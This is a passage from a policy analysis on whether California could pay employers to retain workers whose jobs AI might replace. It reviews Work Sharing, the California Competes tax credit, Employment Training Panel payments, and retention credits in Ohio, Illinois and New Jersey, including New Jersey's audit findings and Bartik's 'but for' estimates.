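In 2020 the federal government removed most of the financial reasons for employers not to join Work Sharing. It paid the full cost of the program's benefits until the end of December. Until late July it also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that people whose hours had only been cut received the supplement too. With it, the analyst would have lost $500 a week in wages and received $690 in benefits. Von Wachter told the newspaper that there was "a lot of free money floating around," but few employers took advantage of it.

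This suggests that tax charges are not the main reason for low use, but 2020 was an unusual year. Many businesses had to close completely, and Work Sharing does not cover a cut of more than 60 percent. Others took forgivable loans from the federal Paycheck Protection Program. A firm could also lay people off temporarily, without submitting a plan or dealing with weekly forms, and let them draw full benefits plus the $600.

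Employers in other states had the same alternatives, but some of those states used short-time work far more. Early in the pandemic, it reached 42 percent of new unemployment claims in Oregon and 35 percent in Michigan, which had no such program in the previous recession. Of the 27 programs that Rodriguez and colleagues compared over the whole pandemic, only those in Washington, D.C., and four states had a lower share than California's. All the American programs were small by European standards, since more than 30 percent of employees in France, Switzerland and Britain were on short-time schemes at the peak.

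Paperwork was a particular problem in California. Bailey Brown, a human resources manager at a sports retailer in San Luis Obispo, told CalMatters that the weekly routine involved entering each colleague's reduced hours in a spreadsheet, calculating the payments, printing everything and mailing it to EDD. Brown's own payments stopped for six weeks, and months later $5,300 was still missing.

EDD opened an online system that October, and AB 1731 required the department to send workers their claim forms within five days of receiving an application. Employers can now apply and submit forms online, but they still have to certify every participant's hours each week. The 2026 guide to certifying hours is 41 pages long and still says that all claims go by mail.

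Many employers have also never heard of the program. Houseman, Bennici and colleagues (2017), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Short-Time Compensation Program in Iowa and Oregon*, tested whether telling employers about such a program makes a difference. Both states ran 12-month information campaigns starting in autumn 2014. In Iowa and the Portland area, the researchers randomly chose which employers would receive the information, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's brief on the study (2017). In the rest of Oregon, they used a comparison without random assignment, which provides weaker evidence.

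In Oregon, the campaign raised the number of employers adopting short-time work by an estimated 58 to 100 percent. In Iowa, more employers learned about the program but its use did not rise, probably in part because the economy was strong and few firms needed to cut hours. Better information helps mostly when firms are already considering layoffs. Even doubling the number of participating firms may not add many, because so few used the program before.

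Houseman and colleagues also found that most employers who had used short-time work liked it and did not see its cost as a barrier. That is encouraging for renewals, but past users would not include employers who had rejected the program because of its cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensated Work Sharing Arrangements (Short-Time Compensation) as an Alternative to Layoffs* (2016) listed employer costs among the key reasons for low use, along with lack of awareness and administrative complexity.

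California has also tried outreach. By August 2023, EDD had sent more than 3,700 emails to employers that looked financially stressed in data from Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company. The 31 percent rise in applications came during this campaign, but EDD had also just simplified the application and did not report a comparison group, so the increase could have come from the emails, the simpler application, or employers' worries about the economy.

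### Whether it saves jobs

In *Short-Time Compensation as a Tool to Mitigate Job Loss* (2014), Katharine Abraham and Susan Houseman compared total employment during the Great Recession in the 17 states that then had short-time work programs with total employment in the states that didn't. They concluded that the programs may have saved a significant number of manufacturing jobs but were generally too small to do much about total job losses.

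Rodriguez and colleagues used California's records to follow people who started claims in early 2009. Two years later, about 80 percent of those who had been on Work Sharing were still with the same employer. The figure was just under 50 percent for people who had drawn partial unemployment benefits while working, and about 20 percent for people who had drawn full benefits.

These differences do not measure how many jobs the program saved. Most people on full benefits had already lost their jobs, so their retention was bound to be lower. Firms that value their staff are also more likely to choose Work Sharing, and might have kept more of them anyway. Before they claimed, participants already earned about $12,000 a quarter, compared with about $8,000 in the other two groups, and had worked more steadily for the same employers. The pattern was similar in manufacturing alone, but firms within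 that industry still differ from one another.

Keeping the job did not fully protect participants' pay either. After an initial recovery, those still employed earned 10 to 15 percent less than before their claim, a loss similar to that of the other two groups. Results were better in the pandemic, when average earnings in all three groups returned to or exceeded their earlier level within two years. The quick return of demand contributed a lot to that recovery.

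A study of the program's effects in California may give a better answer. The think tank Equitable Growth awarded $80,000 for it, and noted in *Evaluating the Labor Market Effects of Short-Time Compensation in California* (2024) that, for lack of data, little is known about whether the program works. No results appear to be public yet.

### When the work does not come back

EDD presents Work Sharing as help through a temporary setback and tells employers on its website that they cannot use it "as a transition to a layoff." The law is broader and requires the employer to certify that the shorter hours replace "temporary or permanent layoffs, or both." In its guide, EDD also tells firms that must shrink permanently that they can use the program to avoid layoffs. A firm that needs fewer people because of AI could therefore qualify, provided it does not plan to lay workers off when the work sharing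 ends.

The larger problem is that such a firm has little reason to apply, since Work Sharing pays it nothing to keep workers. An employer accepts the paperwork and the cost of extra health insurance because it expects to need its trained workers again. If software has permanently taken over a fifth of the work, dismissing a fifth of the staff saves as much in wages as cutting everyone's hours by a fifth, and it also saves on benefits.

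The program could still help an employer that wants to shrink without layoffs. For example, suppose software takes over 20 percent of the work in a claims department of 100 people, and the firm puts everyone on a four-day week. If ten people quit or retire in the first year, the other 90 share the work of 80, so their hours are only 11 percent below normal. Once one or two more leave, the cut in hours falls below the 10 percent minimum and the payments stop. By the end of the second year, normal departures could bring the department close to 80 people, all back on full-time hours.

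This works only if the software's share of the work stops growing. If it reaches 40 percent in the second year, the firm must make another large cut in hours, and the workers have spent a year on lower pay in a shrinking occupation. Work Sharing payments also come out of the same yearly entitlement as ordinary unemployment benefits, so a worker laid off after six months on a four-day week has about five fewer weeks of full benefits left.

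The time off could be more valuable if workers used it to train. California law allows this and treats workers in approved training as available for work, whether the employer provides the training or federal job-training funds pay for it. One free day a week is about 400 hours a year, enough for a substantial course. A worker who trains while employed also avoids a gap in work and keeps health insurance.

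But Work Sharing does not pay for the course or require the firm or the worker to arrange one. The worker must accept any work the employer offers on the free day, which could make it hard to attend classes at fixed times. More intensive training would require a deeper cut in hours, which few people could afford on these benefits. An analyst who spent three days a week in class would lose $1,500 in weekly wages and receive $270 in benefits.

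## California's job tax credits and training payments

Unlike Work Sharing, which pays workers, some California programs pay employers. The best known, the California Competes Tax Credit, cuts a company's state income tax if it adds staff and invests in the state. Its rules also make some allowance for jobs that a company already has. Economists have been able to measure the credit's effects unusually well.

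### How a company wins a credit

The Legislature created the California Competes tax credit in 2013 to replace the state's enterprise zones, local tax breaks that research had found did not create jobs. Most tax credits go to every business that qualifies, but companies have to compete for this one, and GO-Biz negotiates a separate contract with each winner.

A company in any industry can apply during three periods a year. It names the credit it wants, at least $20,000, and says how many people it will hire and how much it will invest over five years. GO-Biz then works out a ratio, which GO-Biz's *California Competes Tax Credit Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines in this way:

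ratio = credit requested ÷ (five years' pay for added full-time employees + investment)

A company that asks for $1 million and promises $30 million in new pay and $20 million in new equipment has a ratio of 0.02. GO-Biz starts with the lowest ratio and moves up the list until the requests add up to twice the credits on offer in that round. These companies go on to a second phase, in which staff judge whether the credit would change the company's plans and then negotiate terms. A committee of five, including the state treasurer and the finance director, votes on each contract in public and almost always agrees with GO-Biz.

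Only added jobs count in the ratio. An insurer that offered to keep 500 claims staff and hire nobody would have no new pay to include, so it would probably rank behind every company that planned to grow.

Existing jobs matter at two other points. A company can skip the ranking if a senior officer certifies that without the credit its project may go to another state, or that it may "terminate or relocate all or a portion of its employees to another state." This seems aimed at companies that might leave California, though an employer planning to replace staff with software might be able to sign it too. In the second phase, the first factor on GO-Biz's list is the number of jobs a business will "create or retain." The application form also asks whether a project is for growth, retention or relocation, according to the Senate Committee on Revenue and Taxation's *Personal Income Tax Law* (2026),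 an analysis of a bill to change the credit. But since 2018 the law has required GO-Biz to consider how far the credit will lead to new jobs that no California business would otherwise create.

The state has sometimes used the credit to keep a company from leaving. In 2016 it awarded Yamaha, the audio equipment maker, $3 million to stay in California. More often, a threat to existing jobs helps a company's application, but the state awards the credit for something other than keeping those jobs. In a contract published by GO-Biz (2022), Anvaya Solutions, a security technology firm, certified that it might dismiss or move some of its California employees. In return for the credit, it agreed to hire more people and buy software licenses and patents.

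### Milestones and recapture

Each contract starts from the company's current headcount and sets yearly targets for staff, pay and investment. Tesla, for example, had about 6,500 employees in 2014 and promised to reach about 11,000 in five years. A company that misses any target in a year earns no credit for that year, but a standard clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Credit Clause in Contracts*, lets it collect the credit later if it catches up before the contract ends. The company must keep the jobs for three more years after the five years are over.

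Some contracts protect existing jobs directly. One reproduced by Law Insider gives the company no tax credit unless it keeps at least 44 full-time employees at its Merced facility for the whole term. It also excludes anyone transferred from a related company, so the company cannot meet its target that way. Keeping the 44 employees is not enough by itself to earn the credit.

The state's tax agency, the Franchise Tax Board, checks the company's books and reports possible breaches to GO-Biz. The committee can then cancel the credit or make the company repay it, which California calls recapture. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Competes Extension* (2026) found that the state had recaptured almost 55 percent of the credits it awarded between 2014 and 2020. In April 2026 the committee recaptured the payments company Stripe's entire $28.5 million credit, because Stripe's contract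 had run out before the company earned any of it (GO-Biz, 2026).

The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on the budget, pointed out that a high recapture rate can mean the program is working, since the state pays nothing for jobs that never appear. It can also mean that GO-Biz backed too many projects that were unlikely to succeed. Either way, the number of jobs companies promise does not reliably predict the number they create.

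### More credits than takers

Newsom signed a five-year extension of the program, to mid-2033, in July 2026. The state had awarded more than $1.8 billion since 2019 to 271 businesses, which promised over 75,000 jobs, according to the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom extends business incentive program, bolstering California’s nation-leading job creation* (2026). That is about $24,000 for each promised job, before subtracting any money the state recaptures.

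The normal allocation is $180 million a year, but recaptured and unused credits become available again. GO-Biz's *California Competes Tax Credit Application Periods for Fiscal Year 2026-2027* (2026) lists $819.8 million available for the year. Demand is much lower. GO-Biz awarded $75 million in 2024–25, and companies used only $44 million of credits on their 2023 tax returns.

One reason is that the credit can only reduce a tax bill, so an unprofitable startup gets nothing from it unless it becomes profitable within the next few years. For large companies, the limit is the state's cap on most business tax credits of $5 million per company per year. Andersen (2026), a tax advisory firm, reports that the 2026–27 budget extended the cap through 2029.

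So much credit is available that companies hardly have to compete. In the first round of 2014–15, the highest request to reach the second phase was about $0.014 of credit for every dollar of pay and investment the company promised. In one round of 2024–25, it was $1.939. After the first phase, the outcome depends on the judgment of GO-Biz's staff.

More than half of the money awarded between 2021 and 2025 went to advanced manufacturers, such as makers of chips and aircraft parts. The share going to accountants, law firms and similar businesses has fallen sharply since 2018. The Legislative Analyst's Office considers this sensible, because such firms have to be near their clients and would stay in California anyway. But that reasoning considers only the risk that jobs will move to another state, and an accounting firm that stays in California could still replace its junior staff with software.

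The program can also support jobs at companies that sell AI software. The committee's June 2026 agenda (GO-Biz, 2026) included a $4.5 million credit for Eleven Labs, which makes AI voice software, in return for 173 added jobs. The ratio covers only the applicant's own staff, so it leaves out any job changes at its customers.

### What the credit did for employment

Companies that win a hiring credit usually grow faster than those that don't, but many were going to grow anyway. *Firm Responses to Hiring and Investment Subsidies* (Hyman, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by comparing companies ranked just inside the cutoff with those just outside it. The cutoff depends on everyone else's application, so a company can't know it when applying. Which side a company lands on is therefore close to luck, and the two groups should be alike in other ways.

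The four economists matched applicants from 2014 to 2017 with confidential Census Bureau records. They excluded firms with less than $2 million in yearly revenue, which had competed under different rules. That left between 1,600 and 1,800 applicants. Two years before applying, companies on either side of the cutoff had nearly the same number of employees in California. Two to three years after applying, those that had just passed employed about 30 percent more people than those that had just failed. Other methods gave differences between 11 and 32 percent.

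These figures measure the effect of passing the first phase, not of winning a credit. Passing raised a company's chance of an award by only 16 percentage points, from about 19 percent to 35 percent, because GO-Biz turned down most companies that passed and gave credits to some that had skipped the ranking. If all the growth came from these additional winners, a 30 percent average gain would mean that they nearly tripled in size, which is hard to believe when the program's median winner promised 31 jobs. Even the 11 percent estimate would mean that they grew by roughly 70 percent. The margin of error around the 30 percent figure is also wide, running from almost zero to about 67 percent. The credit probably raised employment, but the size of the increase is unclear from this study.

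The program did not appear to pull jobs out of other states. If companies had grown in California and stayed the same size elsewhere, the share of their staff outside California should have fallen by about 3 percentage points. It fell by 1 point at most, so their operations elsewhere probably grew a little too. The direct estimates of employment in other states were too imprecise to be very informative.

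An earlier version of *Firm Responses to State Hiring Subsidies*, by Hyman, Freedman and colleagues, reported that the gains were largest in disadvantaged parts of California. In the 2024 version, that result was too uncertain to rely on, but the Senate committee was still repeating it to legislators in April 2026.

### What each job cost

Hyman and colleagues put the program's cost at $7,721 per job, in total rather than per year. They divided the credits that companies actually received by the number of full-time employees those companies added. That number includes jobs that would have been added without the credit. If half of the jobs were of that kind, the cost of each job the credit created would be about $15,400.

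*A Hiring Incentive that Works* (Neumark, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the research for the Public Policy Institute of California, gives a lower cost per job of $3,315, which also counts jobs at other businesses nearby. The study behind it, *Combining Rules and Discretion in Economic Development Policy* (Freedman, Neumark and Khanna, 2021), found that each subsidized job raised the number of people working in the same census tract by more than two. Some of those people may have previously worked in a neighboring tract, which would make the true cost per job higher.

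The economists also estimated that workers gain up to $5.66 for each dollar the state spends, a figure that has helped the program's reputation. They started with average pay of $60,908 in the new jobs and subtracted $23,400, a year of unemployment benefits at the maximum rate, to get a gain of $37,508 per worker. They then took the $7,721, added 10 percent for administration and subtracted the income tax the worker would pay, which left a net cost of $6,629:

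$37,508 ÷ $6,629 = 5.66

This calculation assumes that every new employee would otherwise have been out of work and that the credit created every subsidized job. The economists say their employment estimate accounts for windfall, meaning jobs that would have existed without the credit. But they use that estimate only to work out average pay, which would be the same if the program had created a tenth as many jobs. If half the jobs were windfall, the same method would give about $2.50 per dollar, which would still be a good return.

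The study's more basic limit for a retention subsidy is that it cannot show whether the credit stopped any company from cutting jobs. Companies that certified they might leave the state or cut staff skipped the ranking, so the cutoff did not affect them. About a third of the applicants near the cutoff were in this group. The comparison therefore measures what the credit did for companies that wanted to expand.

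The awards in the study also predate the 2018 changes. At that time, more companies were competing for less money. Neumark and colleagues warn against assuming that a much larger program would do as well, because GO-Biz may have been picking the few firms that were ready to grow. The records stop two to three years after the application, so nobody knows how many jobs outlasted the contracts.

Most state hiring credits have done worse. In *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits* (2017), David Neumark and Diego Grijalva studied credits around the time of the Great Recession and found that they generally did not raise employment. The exceptions included credits for hiring unemployed people and credits that states could take back. Some credits led to more hiring but not more jobs, which suggests that employers were replacing staff faster. A credit for keeping workers would at least not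 reward turnover.

### Credits for hiring particular people

The rules for California's other hiring credit, the New Employment Credit, are too narrow. The credit dates from the same 2013 laws as California Competes, but a company that meets the conditions can claim it without competing. The job must be in an area with high unemployment or poverty, and the new employee must belong to a listed group, such as people who have been out of work for six months, recent veterans or people with a felony conviction. The company must also increase its total full-time staff in California and reserve the credit soon after the hire.

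The credit is 35 percent of the part of the wage between 1.5 and 3.5 times the minimum wage. With the 2025 minimum of $16.50 an hour, an employer had to pay more than $24.75 an hour to get any credit. At $30 an hour, the credit came to about $3,800 a year. Employers rarely pay that much to a new hire who has been jobless for six months, and few have claimed the credit. The Legislature seems to have foreseen the problem, since the law requires the Franchise Tax Board to compare claims with the original estimate every year and suggest ways to increase claims if they fall short (Franchise Tax Board 2026).

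Wider use might not have helped. Employers claim the federal Work Opportunity Tax Credit, which covers up to 40 percent of first-year wages for disadvantaged workers, for more than two million hires a year. *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies*, a study using Wisconsin records, found that the credit had no effect on whether those workers were hired, what they earned or how long they stayed. One explanation was that employers thought it legally risky to ask applicants whether they qualified, so the credit could hardly influence whom they chose. Employers already know who their own staff are, so a retention subsidy would avoid that problem.

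The Governor of California's order names two programs as examples of subsidized employment, and both work more directly. Counties use CalWORKs money to pay some or all of the wages, usually for several months, when an employer hires a parent who receives cash aid. San Francisco started a wage subsidy called JobsNOW in 2009 with federal stimulus money. Both programs give people recent experience and a reference, and let employers try out new workers at low cost. Because both pay only for new hires, a company could in principle dismiss a clerk and later receive a subsidy for hiring another.

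### Paying for training after the worker has stayed

The Employment Training Panel, a state agency the Legislature created in 1982, comes closer to paying for retention. It reimburses employers for training workers, most of whom they already employ. Much of the money goes to businesses with competitors outside California, on the theory that better-trained workers help those businesses survive.

A company first agrees on a training plan with the Panel. It earns the payment for a worker only if they finish the training and then stay in the job for at least 90 days, at or above a set wage. In industries such as construction, where people often change employers, 500 hours of work within 272 days can count instead. This version protects the person's employment rather than a particular job, which may be a more realistic aim if AI is shrinking an occupation.

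Employers fund the Panel through the Employment Training Tax, which is 0.1 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or at most $7 per worker per year. California has roughly 15 million private-sector jobs, so the tax should raise over $100 million a year. With $100 million, the state could pay a subsidy of $10,000 per job for 10,000 jobs.

Ninety days is also a short time to require employers to keep workers. Most people who have just finished a course at their employer's expense would still be there three months later without the rule, and many companies would have trained them anyway. The rule does stop an employer from collecting public money for training people it is about to dismiss. To find out whether the payments save jobs, researchers would have to compare trained workers with similar workers at companies that applied and were turned down, much as Hyman and colleagues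 did for the tax credit.

### What a retention subsidy could borrow

Much of the California Competes contract would also work for existing jobs. The state could pay at the end of each year, after checking payroll records, and recapture the money if the company cut staff soon afterward. It could copy the Merced contract's minimum headcount and its rule against counting transferred employees. It could also require training, as the Panel does, so that workers are better placed to find other work if the subsidized job ends.

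The rule that lets companies meet hiring targets late would need to change. The state still gets 50 new jobs if a company creates them a year later than promised. But a company that dismisses 50 people in March and hires 50 others in December has not kept its workers, even though its headcount recovers. A retention contract would have to track individual employees as well as total headcount.

The ranking formula would not work if it simply counted the pay of existing staff, because large employers whose jobs were in no danger would take most of the money. A company that pays 1,000 employees $80,000 a year each would count $400 million in pay over five years. If it asked for a $4 million credit, its ratio would be 0.01, better than that of the company in the earlier example that planned to add $50 million in pay and investment.

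GO-Biz would also lose its main check on what companies claim. A business that exaggerates its hiring plans forgoes the credit unless it hires the people, but it could exaggerate its layoff plans and qualify just by keeping its staff. GO-Biz could ask for board papers or contracts with software suppliers as evidence of what a company had intended, but no later event would show whether the layoffs would have happened.

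Timing is another obstacle. Companies that applied between July 20 and August 10, 2026 had to wait until November 12 for the committee to meet. A company that will spend two years building a factory can wait that long, but an employer that has decided to cut a department may have done so by then.

GO-Biz has hundreds of millions of dollars in unused credits, and the law already allows it to consider jobs that a company will retain. The formula that leaves those jobs out is in the program's regulations, so the next administration may be able to give them more weight without a new statute. However, the 2018 requirement to consider new jobs would limit how far it could go.

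## Tax credits for keeping jobs in Ohio, Illinois and New Jersey

Some states go further than California and pay companies for jobs that already exist, usually because the employer might otherwise move away. Ohio has a standing tax credit for this. Illinois passed a special law in 2011 to keep the headquarters of Sears, the department-store chain. New Jersey approved more than $6 billion in credits under two programs, and the state comptroller later found that officials had often failed to check whether the jobs existed.

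### Ohio's standing credit

The purpose of Ohio's Job Retention Tax Credit is "fostering job retention in this state," according to the Ohio Revised Code's *Tax credits to foster job retention*. A state board, the Tax Credit Authority, negotiates an agreement with each company. Manufacturers can apply, as can offices that do a company's administrative work, the kind of workplace AI may affect most.

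An office qualifies if the company has at least 500 full-time equivalent employees or an Ohio payroll of $35 million, and invests at least $20 million at the site over three years. A site in a foreign trade zone, which has special customs rules, can qualify without meeting the employee or payroll minimum. A manufacturer must invest $50 million or 5 percent of the book value of the equipment and other movable property at the site, whichever is less. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Eligibility requirements* adds a test of average hourly wages.

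The board sets a percentage in each agreement, and the state applies it to the company's payroll every year:

annual credit = Ohio payroll × percentage in the agreement

The Ohio Administrative Code's *Tax credit per cent and term* caps Ohio's job retention credit at 75 percent of the state income tax withheld from employees at the site, and normally limits it to ten years. Guidelines from the Ohio Department of Development allow 15 years for payrolls of $40 million or more. A company can use the credit only to reduce its own taxes, but it can carry any unused part forward for three years.

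If Ohio withholds an average of $2,000 a year from each employee at a 500-person office, the company can receive at most $1,500 per job each year, or $7.5 million over ten years. That would cover more than a third of the required $20 million investment and might well persuade a company to renovate its Ohio office instead of building one in Indiana. But $1,500 a year would do little to save a job if software could do the work for $30,000 a year less.

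Each year the company reports its hours, payroll and investment, and the state's development director checks the report before issuing a certificate for the credit. The company must keep the site open for three years after the credit ends, or for seven years in total if that is longer. If it closes the site while the credit is still running, the board can reclaim everything it has paid. If it closes the site after the credit ends but before the required period is over, the board can reclaim up to 75 percent. If the company keeps the site open but misses its employment target, the board can choose how much to reclaim, but must take market conditions into account.

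Companies can meet the employment target and still lay people off. An office can meet the legal minimum through payroll instead of headcount, and 500 people earning $70,000 have the same total payroll as 350 people earning $100,000. A company could replace 150 clerks with software, spend the saved wages on better-paid specialists, and still qualify for the same credit. Manufacturers have to maintain the number of full-time equivalent employees set in their agreement, but Ohio calculates that number by dividing total paid hours by 2,080, so a factory could dismiss people and hire others without breaking the rule.

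Ohio's credit can also help pay for automation. Machinery and equipment count toward the required investment, and the board gives priority to projects that significantly upgrade a site, including through "technology upgrades or other facility modernization." An insurer with 900 employees could buy $20 million of servers for its claims software, promise to keep 500 people, and apply. The board would have to find that the project would keep jobs in Ohio, and it could reasonably do so if the company might otherwise close the office. Operating leases do not count toward the required investment, and a monthly fee for an AI service probably would not either.

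The investment rule makes sense when a company might relocate, because a company that has just put new machinery into a factory is less likely to leave it. But when a company might automate jobs, the rule could subsidize the technology that causes the layoffs. Ohio's legislature last amended the law in October 2023, and it contains no condition on AI.

The state can issue up to $195 million of these credits a year, compared with $13 million in 2010. At $1,500 per job, that would cover 130,000 jobs. The board must also find that the credit is "a major factor" in the company's decision. Outsiders have little chance to check this finding because the financial statements that companies submit are not public records.

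### Sears and the special deal in Illinois

Illinois's main business tax credit, EDGE (Economic Development for a Growing Economy), is mostly for companies that add jobs. In 2011 Sears threatened to move its headquarters out of the Chicago suburb of Hoffman Estates, and Ohio offered it about $400 million to come to Columbus. That December, Illinois lawmakers passed a special law that offered Sears an EDGE credit of $15 million a year for ten years, along with local property tax breaks worth roughly $125 million, if it kept at least 4,250 jobs.

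That came to about $3,500 a year in state credits for each of the 4,250 jobs. But the headquarters had about 6,100 employees at the time, so Sears could cut 30 percent of them and still receive the full credit.

Sears stayed in Illinois for less money than Ohio had offered, but its stores kept losing customers. Layoffs eventually took its headquarters below 4,250 jobs, the minimum for the credit, and the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2018. The minimum stopped Illinois from paying for jobs that no longer existed, but it could not prevent the layoffs. Lawmakers had paid to keep Sears from moving, although the bigger danger was that it would need far fewer workers wherever it was.

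### New Jersey's two programs

New Jersey's Business Retention and Relocation Assistance Grant (BRRAG) was a tax credit for keeping jobs "in danger of being relocated to premises outside of the State" (New Jersey Legislature, *Chapter 161*). A company had to keep at least 50 full-time jobs to qualify (New Jersey Statutes, *Grant of tax credits; qualifications*, 2026). The program closed to new applicants at the end of 2013. A much larger program, Grow New Jersey, became the state's main credit for both new and existing jobs until it expired in mid-2019.

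| | Ohio's retention credit | BRRAG | Grow New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of existing jobs | 500, or a $35 million payroll | 50 | 25 to 50, depending on the industry |
| Required investment | $20 million for offices, up to $50 million for manufacturers | Only if the company stayed at the same location | $20 to $120 per square foot |
| Size of credit | Up to 75% of state income tax withheld | About $3,950 per job on average | $500 to $5,000 per job a year, plus bonuses |
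| Total | Up to $195 million a year | $125 million approved for 31,654 existing jobs | $6.1 billion approved for 48,373 existing and 42,488 new jobs |

Grow New Jersey had lower minimums in some poorer areas, and its credit could last ten years. The average approved award was about $67,000 per job. The state also had to expect benefits worth at least 110 percent of the credit in most cases, counted over 20 years, or longer for some projects.

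The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Grow New Jersey Assistance Program* (2023) required an applicant's chief executive to certify that existing jobs were "at risk of leaving the State or being eliminated." Jobs at risk of "being eliminated" could include those a company planned to give to software. But the program's stated purpose was to keep jobs from moving out of state, and officials had to verify that risk when a company moved jobs within New Jersey. The law included no method for checking whether a job would have been eliminated without the credit.

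### Whether the jobs were there

The New Jersey Economic Development Authority, which ran both programs, relied heavily on what companies told it. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller audited 37 projects with job requirements from four incentive programs, comparing the companies' lists of employees with the wage reports that employers file with the state (*New Jersey Economic Development Authority*, 2019). Auditors could not substantiate 2,993 jobs in 24 of the projects.

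Many of the jobs the auditors questioned may well have existed. Nearly half of them, 1,362, came from two BRRAG projects with missing or incomplete reports, one of which listed no employee names. Another 644 came from two companies that had each claimed the same people under two programs. A further 726 people did not appear in the wage reports, and 261 lacked wages for at least one quarter of the year. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller put the resulting overpayments and mistaken approvals at about $3.9 million. The auditors chose the projects by judgment rather than at random, so these figures can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole program.

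The audit also found weak enforcement. Two of the six BRRAG companies the auditors tested had fallen below their required staffing, and the authority did not notice or take any money back. Another company hired six people in the last two weeks of its reporting period, presumably to reach its target. The authority often lacked a Social Security number or other unique identifier for each employee, so it could not reliably tell who had filled a subsidized job throughout the year.

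Checking whether a company needed the money was harder. Before 2012, the authority accepted an executive's signed statement that the credit was a "material factor" in the decision to stay, without asking for evidence. After that, companies had to compare the costs of New Jersey and another location, but they entered the figures themselves and did not have to document them. Among the Grow New Jersey projects in the sample, the credit covered as little as 3 percent of the extra cost that companies reported for staying, which was probably too little to change their decision, and as much as more than 100 percent, which was more than they needed.

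Some of the claims about other locations were misleading. The Governor's Task Force on EDA Tax Incentives, appointed by Governor Phil Murphy, reviewed more than a million pages of the authority's records. Its *Third and Final Report* (2020) describes consultants who helped companies win credits for jobs that were never at risk of leaving. Fifteen companies won approval after saying they would otherwise go to the same office complex, Blue Hill Plaza, just across the border in New York, according to Insider NJ's *New Jersey Tax Incentive Task Force Releases Third and Final Report Today*. NBC New York reported that a brokerage firm had told one client that companies with no plans to leave New Jersey were using the complex as a "stalking horse."

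Officials at the authority knew that Blue Hill Plaza often appeared in applications, and some groaned when they saw it again, but they kept approving the credits. The Governor's Task Force on EDA Tax Incentives referred awards worth more than $578 million to the authority or law enforcement for possible action. That figure is the maximum value of the awards, not the amount the state had paid, and a referral does not establish that a company did anything wrong.

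In a response published with the 2019 audit, the authority argued that the credits were performance-based and that companies had received less than 9 percent of the roughly $8 billion approved under Grow New Jersey and two related programs. About 88 percent of the jobs in question came from older programs, and another agency had approved more than 1,300 of them. Chief executives certified their statements under penalty of law, and the authority believed it had no legal power to demand Social Security numbers. The authority later calculated that it had saved $342.6 million by reducing awards for 82 companies that missed their job targets, according to NJBIA, a business association.

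This is a good answer to the charge that the state paid for jobs that did not exist. It does little to show whether companies would have kept the jobs anyway, because a company that never planned to leave can easily meet its target.

By the time the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller published its *Follow-Up Report* (2025), the authority had recovered or withheld $3.4 million in improper awards and had introduced rules against counting an employee twice. It now recalculates the expected benefits of each Grow New Jersey project every year, though it assumes the current number of jobs will last for the whole project. Both programs remain closed to new applicants, but the state is still paying for earlier awards. In 2022 and 2023, the authority certified $754 million in Grow New Jersey credits.

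### How often a credit changes the decision

*'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) collects 34 estimates from 30 studies of tax breaks and grants meant to influence where companies locate, expand or keep jobs. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, concluded that a typical incentive changes the decision of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive it, and that the rest would have done much the same without the money.

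The range is wide because few of the studies are reliable. Bartik sorted the estimates by whether their method was likely to overstate or understate the effect of incentives. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives*, most probably overstated it, and their median was 23.5 percent. The median was zero among those that probably understated the effect, 3.4 percent among those with no obvious bias, and 12.7 percent across all 34 estimates.

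This percentage has a large effect on the cost of each job saved. If a company's threat is to close a whole site, the calculation is:

cost per job saved = credit per job ÷ share of decisions that the credit changes

A typical incentive package is worth about as much to a company as a 3 percent wage subsidy, according to *Bringing Jobs to People* (Bartik 2020). For a worker who earns $60,000, that is $1,800 a year.

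| Share of decisions changed | Yearly cost per job saved |
|---|---|
| 25% (top of Bartik's range) | $7,200 |
| 12.7% (median of all estimates) | $14,200 |
| 3.4% (median of estimates with no obvious bias) | $52,900 |
| 2% (bottom of the range) | $90,000 |

At the top of the range, the credit costs little compared with the earnings people lose after a mass layoff, but at the bottom, the state spends more than the worker's whole salary. A more generous credit would change more decisions, but the state would also pay more to companies that were staying anyway, so Bartik expects the cost per job to be about the same.

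Bartik's preferred estimate is that about one decision in ten depends on the incentive. At that rate, a typical package costs $196,000 for each job it creates, counting payments over 20 years in today's money.

Bartik says incentives can still be worthwhile. A local job can be worth several hundred thousand dollars to an area, partly because the company's suppliers and nearby shops also hire, and partly because people who find work often stay employed for longer. *Bringing Jobs to People* puts the benefits of an average incentive at 1.5 times its cost, though reasonable changes to the assumptions could turn the gain into a loss. The Upjohn Institute's less favorable summary finds a small net benefit if incentives change 12.7 percent of decisions and a loss if they change 3.4 percent.

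The most favorable recent evidence comes from clean energy. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives*, Bartik (2026) examined 50 large projects, mostly battery, electric vehicle and alternative fuel plants. The median incentive was about $385,000 per job, but estimated benefits exceeded costs for 35 projects. The 12 projects with the highest incentives per job all lost money for their states. Bartik recommended moving money from tax breaks to customized training and infrastructure, which were 50 percent more effective per dollar, and reclaiming money when companies cancel or shrink their projects.

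These results do not transfer easily to a retention subsidy because they come from an economic model of big investments, many of them new plants that can attract suppliers. A claims department that keeps its staff does not bring in new suppliers, though it does preserve what its employees spend nearby. Keeping staff also helps people who already live in the area, whereas Bartik estimates that eight out of ten new local jobs ultimately go to people who move there.

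### A threat to move and a threat to automate

When a company threatens to leave, officials can look for evidence outside the company by asking about a rival state's offer, visiting the other building or calling its landlord. New Jersey's law required companies moving jobs within the state to submit leases or similar documents for the out-of-state alternative, if any existed. The owners and brokers of Blue Hill Plaza told the task force they believed companies were using the site to win incentives. The authority might have learned this much earlier by asking them.

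A company that threatens to automate has no rival offer from another state to show. It could produce a budget, the results of a software trial or a quote from an AI supplier, but it would have written most of these itself, and the supplier would readily give a quote to any potential customer. Almost any large office could plausibly argue that software might replace some of its staff.

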